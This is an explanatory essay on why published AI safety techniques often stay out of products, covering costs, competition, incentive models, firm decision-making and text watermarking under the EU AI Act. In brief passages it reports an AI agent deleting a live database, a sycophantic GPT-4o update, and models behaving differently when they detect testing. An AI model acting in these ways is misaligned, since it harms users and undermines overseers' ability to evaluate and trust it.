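# Why published AI safety techniques often go unused in products, and what would make their use mandatory

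## From research paper to product: the gap and the terms used to describe it

An AI safety technique is a technical method for lowering the chance or severity of harm from an AI system. Examples include filters that block dangerous requests, training that teaches a model to refuse them, limits on which files an AI program can access, and hidden marks that identify text or pictures as machine-generated. Universities and AI companies have published more than a thousand papers on AI safety and reliability since 2020. Many of the methods never reach production systems, which are the ones that users or customers rely on, and others arrive years late. Adoption means running a technique by default in a production system, so announcing or testing a safeguard does not count.

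In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they called for standards and policies to bring everyday practice up to the state of the art. They wrote that better methods would not be enough unless developers also had incentives to use them and were held accountable when they did not. The participants gave no count of preventable incidents. They wrote "many" in the summary but "some" in a later chapter, where they also added "likely".

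In July 2025, an AI coding agent sold by the company Replit deleted a live database. An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out tasks itself, for instance by running commands or editing files. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, attribute the loss to settings that let the agent write to live systems during a development task. Software engineers have long kept test systems separate from live ones as a matter of routine.

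### The route into a product

An idea goes through roughly six steps before it becomes a safeguard that protects ordinary users: publication, replication, testing against attacks, engineering at scale, a decision to include it in a product, and being turned on by default. A technique can fail at any of these steps, for different reasons at each. Some safeguards skip steps, because companies also build filters in-house without publishing them.

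A paper usually shows that a method works on a few models and a fixed set of test cases, but the method may depend on conditions that no product meets. One example is a mathematical proof that a model will satisfy a safety condition. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), such proofs assume that real use will match the test conditions, and nobody can yet scale them to large models.

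In replication, other teams test the method on other models, languages and kinds of data. Chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are rare in their training data, so a safeguard that seems to work well in English may be less effective in Swahili.

Tests under attack are harder to pass, because a method that works on average can still fail against someone trying to beat it. One public effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers sometimes still use techniques that fail these tests. In adversarial training, for example, they show a model known attacks and train it to withstand them. This makes misuse harder, even though attackers keep finding new attacks, and Bengio and colleagues describe the method as almost ubiquitous in leading models.

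A filter that reads every message needs extra computing power. This compute overhead may take up one line in a paper, but a company pays for it on every request. Smaller firms that build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, often have to assemble their own protection from overlapping, incompatible tools. That adds development time and cost, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), whereas most closed models that firms reach over the internet come with some filters. The paper grew out of a meeting of some 45 experts, several from organisations that release or promote open models. It offers informed testimony about obstacles but does not measure how often each one is decisive.

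Before a safeguard goes into a product, someone with authority has to decide it is worth having. Cost and competition strongly influence that decision, and so does the risk of annoying users. For example, asking the user to approve every risky action gives strong protection, but a single programming task can trigger dozens of requests, and people who see too many stop reading them.

Whether a technique gets used also depends on the organisation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It found that toolkits and guidelines have spread, but staff still lack training, steady support from their employers, and tools that suit their particular product. Most of the studies rely on interviews, with about 27 people on average, and they cover fairness and privacy as well as safety. They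 are good evidence of what gets in the way of this work, but not of how well any product protects its users.

A safeguard that customers must switch on protects only those who do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that consumer agents tend to come with guardrails, while platforms on which businesses build their own agents, such as Zapier and Salesforce, generally offer them as optional modules. Similarly, when one firm connects its software to another firm's model, the connection may lack the protections in the model developer's own chat application. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found little or no published research on how many firms add their own.

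### Why a technique stays unused

When a product doesn't use a published technique, outsiders can't see why. The technique may not work well enough. It may work but be too expensive, cause too much delay or make the product too much less useful. Or these drawbacks may be small, but the technique brings no benefit to the company that would have to install it.

The study by Wang and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. They compared 59 academic papers with 21 agent products as of April 2026. Two kinds of defence from the papers appeared in none of the products. One is intent anchoring, in which the system checks each action against the user's original request, often using a second model. The other is trust labelling, in which users mark data sources as more or less trustworthy and the marks limit what the agent may do with data from each source. Defences that rely on direct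 human instructions were common: 16 products let users restrict what the agent can reach, 15 ask for approval of individual actions, and 14 accept written policies.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to unreliable automated defences, not to laziness in industry. They argue that an attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool the model that checks it, and that a request like "fix this bug" gives too little information to judge an action by. These are good reasons, but zero adoption does not prove that they are the cause. Sellers might prefer approval requests however good the alternatives were, because approval requests move responsibility to the user. The mismatch between research and products is also smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary calls the two absent defences, trust labelling and intent anchoring, the most heavily studied, but the paper's table lists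 eight papers on the first and five on the second. The largest group, 13 papers, is about written policies, which two thirds of the products have.

Sandboxing, which means running an agent in a closed-off environment, is a better example of a technique that works but has a drawback. It limits the damage the agent can do, but it also keeps the agent from doing some of the tasks people want it for.

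Few companies that sell AI agents have reason to make them identifiable to websites, even though doing so costs very little. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of 30 agent products publish a stable name and a range of internet addresses by which a website can recognise them, while six use the signature of an ordinary Chrome browser. Identification mainly benefits website owners, and an agent that is easy to recognise is easy to block. This is the usual pattern with external harm, which falls on people other than the company whose product causes it: the company pays for prevention and other people get most of the benefit.

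In practice, a technique often goes unused for a mix of reasons. Text watermarking hides a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words to show that the text came from an AI system. OpenAI withheld it partly for commercial reasons, and several large developers adopted it when EU law required marking in August 2026. But it also has a technical weakness, because some kinds of editing remove the pattern.

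The right remedy depends on why a technique goes unused. A technique that does not work needs more research, and requiring it by law would lock in a poor tool. An expensive technique may need better engineering, or a rule that imposes the same cost on every competitor. When a technique is cheap and the harm falls on people other than the developer, there is little left to invent, and the case for a legal duty is strongest. Concern for reputation can sometimes lead developers to adopt a technique without a legal duty. François and colleagues call reputation a key motive for developers where regulation is missing or unsettled. It presumably works best for harms that the public can see and trace to a product.

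### Kinds of rule

A mandate is a legal duty to use a technique or to achieve a result that in practice requires it.

A prescriptive rule requires a specific mechanism. A building code might require a smoke alarm in every bedroom, and an AI version would require a particular kind of watermark. Such rules are easy to check because an inspector only has to confirm that the mechanism is there, but they become outdated if something better comes along.

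A performance standard sets a measurable result and leaves the method open. For example, a town may limit the noise that reaches a concert ground's neighbours and let the organiser choose whether to turn down the amplifiers, build a wall or move the stage. For AI, a regulator might require that a model refuse a given share of dangerous requests in a test. This works only if the model behaves the same way in real use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in the two.

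A management-based rule makes a company write, publish and follow its own safety plan. Food-hygiene law in many countries similarly makes a restaurant identify the hazards in its kitchen, write down how it will control them, and keep records, though the restaurant rarely has to publish these documents. This approach suits fields where the company knows more than the regulator. Its weakness is that the company largely decides how strict the plan will be. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated voluntary plans of this kind for their most advanced models, and most such plans contain no explicit numerical limit on risk.

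The term "state of the art" also causes confusion. Researchers use it to mean the best result anyone has achieved, even if it is very recent. In law, it often means the level of practice that a field already treats as established, which may exclude recent research. A company can therefore meet a legal duty to follow the state of the art while using techniques well behind those in published research.

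### How large the gap is

Nobody has measured the whole distance between research and products. The available studies count papers, or count what companies disclose.

Strauss and colleagues gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight topics. Separately, they searched titles and abstracts for words that point to high-risk uses and harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they credited each institution in proportion to its share of the authors.

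By this method, 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4 percent) and 217 of the universities' 3,578 (6 percent) dealt with the high-risk areas. These percentages are shares of all generative-AI papers, not of the 1,178 safety papers. The companies had 8 papers on misinformation and the universities had 53. Companies wrote more about training models to behave well and about testing them before release.

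The keyword search is crude. It counts a laboratory experiment as work on a high-risk area if the abstract contains the word "financial", but misses a study of real users that uses other words. A larger problem is that paper counts don't reliably show which safeguards products use. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, yet they describe content moderation as widely deployed. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) reports 8 to 12 times as much work on training as on protections that operate while a system runs, but it also notes that well-known runtime protections appear mainly in technical reports and product documentation. A safeguard can therefore be common in products even if few papers study it, and the reverse is also possible. Paper counts do show where outsiders have little published evidence to go on.

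Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 widely used agents, using what was public at the end of 2025. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Nine products had documented sandboxing or a similar form of isolation, seven had documented defences against hidden instructions in the material an agent reads, and three had documented tests by outsiders. Anthropic's Claude Code had information in all eight categories, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had it in one.

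A product marked "none found" may still have the safeguard, because the researchers did not test the products and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments when asked to check the entries. Definitions also affect the counts. Wang and colleagues found limits on an agent's reach in 16 of 21 products, a much higher share than the nine of 30 with sandboxing, but a setting that restricts an agent to one folder is much weaker than an isolated machine.

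In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues found a lack of evidence on how far safeguards reduce risk in real use, and on how to encourage or enforce their adoption across different kinds of companies. It is also unclear to what degree developers keep their voluntary commitments and what stops them when they do not. An earlier study found that companies had kept such commitments unevenly. Policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems, so they often cannot tell whether a missing safeguard failed in testing, cost too much, or never had support inside the company.

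## Why a developer may leave a working safety technique out

A safety technique can work well outside its paper and still stay out of products, because the company that would pay for it gets only part of the benefit. In simplified form, adopting a technique pays for a company when

C + L < s × H

C is the yearly cost of running the technique, including computing power and engineers' time. L is the revenue the company loses because its product becomes slower, refuses more requests or does less. H is the monetary value of the harm the technique prevents in a year, and s is the share of that harm the company would otherwise bear through refunds, lawsuits or lost customers.

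A developer may leave out a working safety technique because it bears the full cost of using the technique but only part of the harm the technique prevents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a technique costs $2 million a year to run, loses the company $1 million in revenue and prevents $10 million of harm. A company that bears a fifth of the harm would give up $3 million to save $2 million, so it leaves the technique out. Adoption would make society at least $7 million better off, and more if some of the lost sales move to a rival, since the rival gains what the company loses. The company would adopt the technique if its share of the harm rose above 30 percent, and liability for damage is one way to raise that share.

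According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. For instance, a person who appears in a fake sexual image suffers psychological and social harm that doesn't show up in the accounts of the company whose model produced the image.

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build AI agents. Twenty-two described the engineering work needed for safeguards, which they have to keep updating as new attacks appear. Twelve described a loss of performance, because many safeguards work by restricting what the agent can do, and six mentioned the time and money that extra checks take. These counts show how many developers raised each problem in an hour's interview at one company, not how often each problem leads developers to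 leave a safeguard out.

### Competition between two companies

The revenue a company loses by adopting a technique depends on what its rivals do. In an invented example, two companies sell similar chatbots. A safety technique saves a company $5 million a year in expenses such as refunds and legal claims, and costs $2 million a year to run. If only one company adopts it, that company also loses $8 million a year in sales to its rival, whose chatbot has fewer restrictions, for a net loss of $5 million. If both adopt it, neither loses customers and each gains $3 million a year.

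| | Company B adopts | Company B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Company A adopts | A: 3, B: 3 | A: −5, B: 8 |
| Company A does not adopt | A: 8, B: −5 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B adopts the technique, A earns 3 by adopting it and 8 by not adopting it. If B does not adopt it, A loses 5 by adopting and breaks even by not adopting. A is therefore 5 better off without the technique whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So neither adopts it, and each earns 0 instead of the 3 it would have earned if both had adopted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result does not depend on any harm to outsiders.

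An expected penalty above 5 for not adopting the technique leads both companies to adopt it. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a fine of 60 with a one-in-ten chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 6. With a penalty of 6, a company that doesn't adopt gets 2 if its rival adopts and −6 if its rival doesn't. Adopting gives it 3 or −5, which is better in both cases. When both adopt, neither pays the fine and each earns 3 more than it did without the rule.

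The penalty has to apply to both companies. If it applies only to A, then A adopts the technique and loses 5 while B gets 8. Governments face a similar problem with developers abroad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may hesitate to require measures that slow development if they think other countries are not requiring them.

In the example, each company would adopt the technique without any rule if adopting it alone reduced its sales by less than 3. A background filter that customers never notice may meet that condition, but a visible restriction is less likely to. Some of the users OpenAI surveyed about text watermarking said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

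Economists studied races like this long before modern AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on models of patent races from around 1980 and calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism. It also cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race under a shared risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough. A company that skips a safeguard against a shared disaster may suffer from the disaster too, so skipping it is less attractive than in the table.

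Companies compete with the same rivals repeatedly, so they can respond to what those rivals did before. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. Their choices depended on the opponent's previous behaviour, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This suggests that restraint can last while both sides show it, and that the company in second place is the most likely to abandon it. However, the participants were playing a simplified game, and a company's board has more information and more at stake.

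### Model providers and the firms that build on them

Many AI products involve two companies, one that trains the model and one that builds a product on it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a mathematical model to work out which of them would pay for safety. In it, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, while the provider loses nothing directly.

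The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much safety training to add, and competes for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/N^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents with very little safety training, N is the effective amount of safety data, and β sets how quickly more data reduces accidents. The provider's data is less suited to each firm's task, so n examples from the provider count as n^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is one half, 10,000 of the provider's examples count as 100 of a firm's own, but they help every firm.

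Tsoy finds that the competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so each tries to stay ahead. But the provider may invest too little, because it benefits from safety only through its fees, and bargaining leaves part of the gain with the firms. Together, the firms would be willing to pay the provider for more safety training, but each negotiates separately and no one collects the money. As long as the firms add training of their own, the shortfall mostly wastes money, because each firm pays for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. If they add none, the shortfall makes the products less safe.

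Safety increases sales in this model, rather than reducing them as in the two-company example, because Tsoy assumes that the firm selling the product pays for its accidents and that extra safety training does not make the AI model less useful. These assumptions make s high and L zero in the inequality.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard raises safety investment if it exceeds what companies already do, and otherwise has no effect. A moderate standard for the provider can increase the industry's combined profit, because it secures training that the firms wanted but could not arrange to buy. A very strict standard reduces profits, and firms may then stop using the provider's model or the provider may leave the market. In Tsoy's model, making the provider share the firms' existing liability changes only the price, because the provider passes the cost back through higher fees.

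Tsoy limits these results to lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer with more training data. The results do not cover catastrophic risks, and they provide little evidence about harm to third parties, which may cost the firm that sells the product almost nothing.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a similar chain of companies and finds that a weak rule that applies only to the downstream firm can make the final product less safe. In the simplest version of the model, one provider and one firm share revenue equal to the final product's safety level, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety improvement it makes. If they split the revenue equally, the provider raises safety to 0.25 and the firm adds another 0.25. The product reaches 0.50 and each company earns 0.1875.

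Now suppose a regulator requires the firm, but not the provider, to reach at least 0.49. The provider can then stop investing. Without the rule, the firm would still have added only 0.25, so the revenue they share would have halved if the provider stopped investing. With the rule, the firm has to make up the difference or leave the market. It raises safety from 0 to 0.49 alone and keeps a profit of about 0.005, while the provider's profit rises to 0.245. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. In Laufer and colleagues' own worked example, the two companies negotiate the revenue split after the regulator announces the rule. The provider gets about 88 percent of the revenue, and safety again ends at 0.49.

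The fall in this example is tiny, and it can happen only when the required level is below what the companies would have reached anyway. But Laufer and colleagues prove that a level that causes a fall exists in every version of this simple game in which both companies get part of the revenue. They also show that rules for both companies can help everyone. If the provider has to reach 0.50 and the firm 1.00, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Neither company would have invested more without knowing that the other had to as well, so the rule serves the same purpose as the penalty in the two-company example.

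Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' assumption that costs rise with the square of the improvement, and to their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. When downstream firms face only a weak rule, the cost assumption seems to matter most. In Tsoy's model, each additional training example costs the same, so a firm aims for the same total level of safety whatever the provider has done, and makes up for any cut by the provider with or without a rule. In Laufer and colleagues' model, each further improvement costs more than the last, so an unregulated firm adds the same amount of safety wherever it starts. It makes up for the provider's cut only when the rule forces it to.

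A provider's incentive to invest in safety also depends on when the companies negotiate. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, the companies agree on how to divide the revenue before anyone invests, so a provider that then skimps on safety keeps its share. In Tsoy's analysis, they set the fee after the provider has invested, and a less safe model earns a lower fee.

Neither paper tests its assumptions on real companies. A firm that can collect its own data and retrain a model probably resembles the firms in Tsoy's model. A firm that can only adjust instructions and filters may soon run out of cheap improvements, as in Laufer and colleagues' model. In either case, a standard below current practice doesn't help.

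### Whether customers reward safety

Tsoy's model formalizes a common reply to worries about incentives, that unsafe products lose customers. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, made this argument to WIRED in December 2025. According to *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, Briefly's summary of the WIRED report, Amodei argued that no customer asks for a less safe product, and more than 300,000 startups, developers and companies use Anthropic's model Claude. A Fortune profile describes Anthropic as having established itself as "the AI company for business" and has a section headed "Safety leads to sales".

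Studies of people who build AI products offer some support for this. Thirteen of the 35 IBM developers ranked risks partly by whether they would put users off, and one prioritized leaks of personal data because clients always worry about them. The review by Deng and colleagues describes companies where work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers visibly wanted it.

Customers mainly reward safety that protects them. Lee and colleagues found that developers prioritized risks that threatened the product's success over wider harms such as job losses. A bank that buys an AI agent will insist that it does not leak account details, but has much less reason to pay for a safeguard that stops other people from using the underlying model to make fake images.

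Customers also have to be able to tell a safer product from a less safe one. Staufer and colleagues found little public information about the safety of AI agents, so buyers often can't compare products even if they want to. A company can then gain more from looking safe than from being safe. Deng and colleagues cite studies of firms that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations and did little about the underlying harm.

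In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was under great commercial pressure and that its safety work made things "even harder". His remark is hard to reconcile with the claim that customers repay the full cost of safety. Neither is strong evidence, since his remark presents the company as making sacrifices and that claim helps to sell the product. But the two are compatible if customers pay for some kinds of safety and not for others.

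### Pressure from outside the company

When customers don't pay for a safeguard, employees, outside assessors or governments may press for it. Such pressure changes which safeguards a company chooses as well as how many. Buck Shlegeris explains why in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a 2026 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

Shlegeris starts from a simple model he often uses, in which a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety and chooses the measures that prevent the most harm for the usefulness lost. In this model, there are two ways to make the developer's products safer. Researchers can invent techniques that reduce usefulness less, or someone can persuade the developer to accept a larger reduction.

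He describes two situations that fit this picture. In one, the developer shares the concerns of safety advocates but has to hurry, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and it would be disastrous if that competitor caught up. In the other, the developer cares less about the risk but will make limited concessions because valued employees can threaten to leave. If those employees understand the risks and choose the concessions, they will ask for the most effective measures within that limit.

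Outside pressure doesn't reliably lead a company to adopt the most effective safeguard when the people applying that pressure have different beliefs or can't judge what works. The company then looks for the cheapest way to satisfy them, which may not be the safeguard that prevents the most harm. An outside assessor has to concentrate on matters it can justify to its own audience. A legislator has to choose, in advance, a measure that inspectors can check, and get it past company lobbyists. A company may therefore adopt a simple, visible safeguard instead of a more effective one that is hard to explain.

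For the most extreme risks, Shlegeris doubts that a law could avoid this by capping the total risk and letting developers find the cheapest way to stay under the cap. He expects companies to run risks so high that a government that believed the figures would take far more drastic action. He would therefore distrust any official assessment that put a company under the cap.

The post is an argument from experience and has no data on how often companies behave in either way. Shlegeris expects both to occur. If he is right, making a technique cheaper is often not enough to get it adopted, because someone with influence over the company must also be able to recognise the technique and check that the company uses it. The penalty in the two-company example reduces harm only if inspectors can tell whether a company is using the technique.

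### Decisions inside the company

A safeguard can be worthwhile for a company as a whole but not for the team that has to build it. That team may bear the delay and the loss of users, while the savings go to the legal department or to another product.

It is often unclear who should decide whether to use a safety technique. Fifteen of the 35 IBM developers said they had limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or that they thought lay outside their job. One depended on a tool with a security weakness and had to work around it because the team in charge of the tool did not consider the weakness a priority. Product managers who work with generative AI, interviewed for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), named uncertainty, diffused responsibility and a lack of incentives as the main barriers to responsible use. They relied on other teams to raise ethical problems.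 When anyone raised a problem at all, the managers often passed the decision to more senior managers.

The companies that train the most advanced models have similar gaps in their written safety plans. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' plans on criteria that included whether they identified who is responsible for each risk. Nine scored 25 percent or less on that criterion, and only Microsoft explicitly named risk owners. On decision-making, the plans were strongest on how to decide whether to go ahead with a model. The scores cover only the written plans, and a company may have clear responsibilities that it hasn't published.

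Launch dates are another reason developers leave safety techniques out. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give this kind of work lower priority than other AI development. Staff often have to fit their checks into the product team's schedule, which leaves time only for superficial tests. Senior managers often resist safeguards that would cost money or delay a launch. The pressure is worse in startups, which may be struggling to survive and seldom have a dedicated team. At IBM, nine developers mentioned time pressure, in some cases because models and products changed faster than the developers could test new safeguards.

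Product measurements also tend to favour leaving a safeguard out. A company can easily count refused requests, slower replies and users who leave, but the accidents a safeguard prevented are much harder to count because they never happened. Lee and colleagues found that developers lacked reliable ways to assess whether their safeguards worked. A team may therefore know C and L fairly precisely but have no figure for H.

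In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and so did the A/B tests, which compare the responses of users on the new version with those of users on the old one. None of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI as having discussed the risk "for a while" without making it an explicit part of its hands-on testing. OpenAI also had research under way on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not made it part of the launch process. It released the update because users liked it, but later withdrew it and called the launch the wrong decision.

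In this case, users' ratings accurately measured what people enjoyed but did not reveal the harm. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, so that it would have a measure of sycophancy as well as user ratings when making the next launch decision.

Companies can also reward safety work. Deng and colleagues report that some now include good records of how a model performs in employees' performance targets, and that this has kept people doing the work even though it is laborious. Regulation can have a similar effect because staff use the risk of breaking the law to win support from managers. This works best where a legal or compliance department already has influence.

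## Text watermarking: withheld for years, then required by the EU

A text watermark costs a developer very little to run, and readers cannot see it. OpenAI had a working version but kept it out of ChatGPT for years, until the EU's AI Act required marking. Google had adopted one earlier without being legally required to. The watermarks now in use can raise false alarms in some kinds of text.

### How the method works

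A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, then uses a random number to choose one. In an example from Google, repeated by Practical Ecommerce, a model continuing the sentence "my favorite tropical fruit is" gives mango a probability of 50 percent, lychee 30, papaya 15 and durian 5.

A watermark changes where the random number comes from. The developer keeps a secret key, and at each step the software combines the key with the last few tokens to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each candidate. These numbers look random, but anyone who has the key and the text can recompute them. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi could tell from a record of the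 moves that they came from its digits.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a method of this kind in 2022, while working at OpenAI. The software raises each candidate's number, u, to the power 1/p, where p is the model's probability for that candidate, and chooses the candidate with the highest result. Suppose the key gives mango 0.40, lychee 0.85, papaya 0.60 and durian 0.70. The result for mango is 0.40 squared, or 0.16. Lychee gets 0.58, papaya 0.03 and durian about 0.001, so the model writes "lychee". The numbers would change after different words, and over many sentences the model would still pick mango half the time and lychee 30 percent of the time.

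The detector recomputes u for each token in a passage, scores the token as −ln(1 − u), and adds up the scores. It doesn't need the model's probabilities. Lychee, with a u of 0.85, scores 1.9. In text written without the key, tokens score 1 on average. Watermarked tokens score higher on average because the method favours high values of u. The average is 1.5 if the model was choosing between two equally likely words, but still 1 if only one word was possible, because the model would have chosen that word whatever its u.

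The table applies this to some invented passages. The last column gives the score that only one unmarked passage in 100 would reach.

| Watermarked passage | Average score | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, each a choice between two equally likely words | 30 | 32 |
| 100 tokens, each a choice between two equally likely words | 150 | 125 |
| 100 tokens of factual text, with such a choice at one token in ten | 105 | 125 |
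| 100 tokens, each such a choice, after someone replaces a quarter of them at random | 112 | 125 |

Short passages usually escape detection because chance variation is large compared with the signal. Factual passages offer too few real word choices to carry a watermark. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Much computer code has the same problem, because a different term would break the program.

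Editing removes a larger share of the watermark's signal than the share of words changed. When the software computes each number from the four preceding tokens, as two watermarks now in use do, a token carries a signal only if it and those four tokens all survive. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, about 24 percent of positions (0.75 to the fifth power) still carry a signal.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text uses a knockout tournament instead of Aaronson's formula. The software draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities, so mango may be drawn more than once. It scores each candidate using the key and the recent tokens. It then compares the candidates in pairs, keeping the higher scorer from each pair, until one is left.

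### Why OpenAI kept its watermark back

By August 2024, OpenAI had working prototypes for watermarking text that were about two years old, according to *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024), a comment on a Wall Street Journal report of the same name. The Journal had seen internal documents about two surveys from April 2023. In one, people worldwide supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. In the other, 69 percent of ChatGPT users thought such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not.

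The surveys suggest that the public wanted AI-written text to be detectable, while many customers did not want their own use detected. Running the watermark would have cost OpenAI almost nothing, since Anthropic reports that its own version has a negligible effect on speed and produces no extra tokens. OpenAI would more likely have lost business from users who objected. But the user survey asked about a situation in which only OpenAI used watermarks, which is the competition problem in the two-company example. It did not measure how many users would object if every major chatbot had one. People also often say they will use a product less and then keep using it as before.

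In 2024 OpenAI gave other reasons for withholding the watermark, BTW Media reported: people acting in bad faith could easily get around it, and it might discourage non-native English speakers from using AI as a writing aid. Willison argues that a watermark on ChatGPT alone would drive away users without preventing much cheating, because a student determined to cheat could switch to another company's model.

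These concerns were reasonable. In 2023 OpenAI had already withdrawn a classifier that tried to recognise AI text by its style, because it was too inaccurate. Some earlier detectors of this type were much more likely to mistake an essay for AI writing if its author was not a native English speaker. A watermark detector avoids this bias because it does not judge style. However, people writing in a second language may use chatbots more often to translate or polish their work, and the watermark detector would correctly flag that text.

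Google, by contrast, tested its SynthID-Text watermark on live traffic to its chatbot Gemini before publishing the method in *Nature* in 2024. It gave watermarked answers to some users and unmarked answers to others, then compared how often each group clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The test covered almost 20 million responses, according to the think tank CEPA, and found no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

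Google went on to use the watermark in Gemini, so fear of losing customers does not always stop a company. Google's incentives may have differed from OpenAI's. It runs a search engine and a video platform that must handle large amounts of machine-made content, and models trained on such content can get worse. A company in that position keeps more of the benefit of watermarking.

### Marks on images

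The law also covers images, sound and video, and there is better evidence on how widely companies marked images before they had to. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 widely used image generators from Google searches, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They requested at least two pictures from each, usually one of a PhD student and one "deep fake" of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then checked the pictures with detection tools and read the developers' documentation and code.

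They found machine-readable marking in 19 of the 50 systems. The most common kind, used by 12 systems, was a note in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the picture. Metadata is easy to remove, and social media sites often strip it automatically. Only eight systems used an invisible watermark in the picture itself.

Nine systems put a visible label on the picture, but users of five of them could remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription.

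Companies that ran their own models were much more likely to mark their pictures. Eight of those ten did, compared with 11 of the other 40. Many of the smaller services used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, whose published software includes a watermark, but the researchers often found no trace of it in the pictures those services produced.

The study may have missed some watermarks, because a company can keep its detection method secret. Meta, for instance, says it marks images invisibly but has not released the model that detects the mark. The researchers reduced this problem by counting a system as marked if its documentation described a watermark, but this assumes the company's documentation is accurate.

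### What the AI Act requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that it can be detected as AI-generated or altered. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as this is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. A company that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Under Article 50(4), organisations that use AI to make deep fakes must also disclose that the content is AI-generated or altered.

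The duty falls on whoever provides the finished system, such as an app or website, not on the developer of the model inside it. A small company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model must therefore mark the chatbot's output, though it can rely on a watermark already built into the model. Systems released under open-source licences are not exempt.

Article 50(2) is closest to a performance standard, but it doesn't name a mechanism or set a minimum detection rate. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) sorts the available methods into five groups, one of which is watermarking. In practice, fewer methods work for chatbot text. Metadata is stored in a file, so it is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email.

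In June 2026, after two drafts, the Commission published a code of practice that fills in some of the detail. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with Article 50. By Anthropic's count, about 190 organisations had signed, including Anthropic and several other large developers. OpenAI also endorsed the code.

The marking duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, Jonniaux (2026) reported in *AI Act* on the eve of the deadline. An EU ban on apps that digitally undress people also took effect on 2 December.

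### What companies had introduced by December 2026

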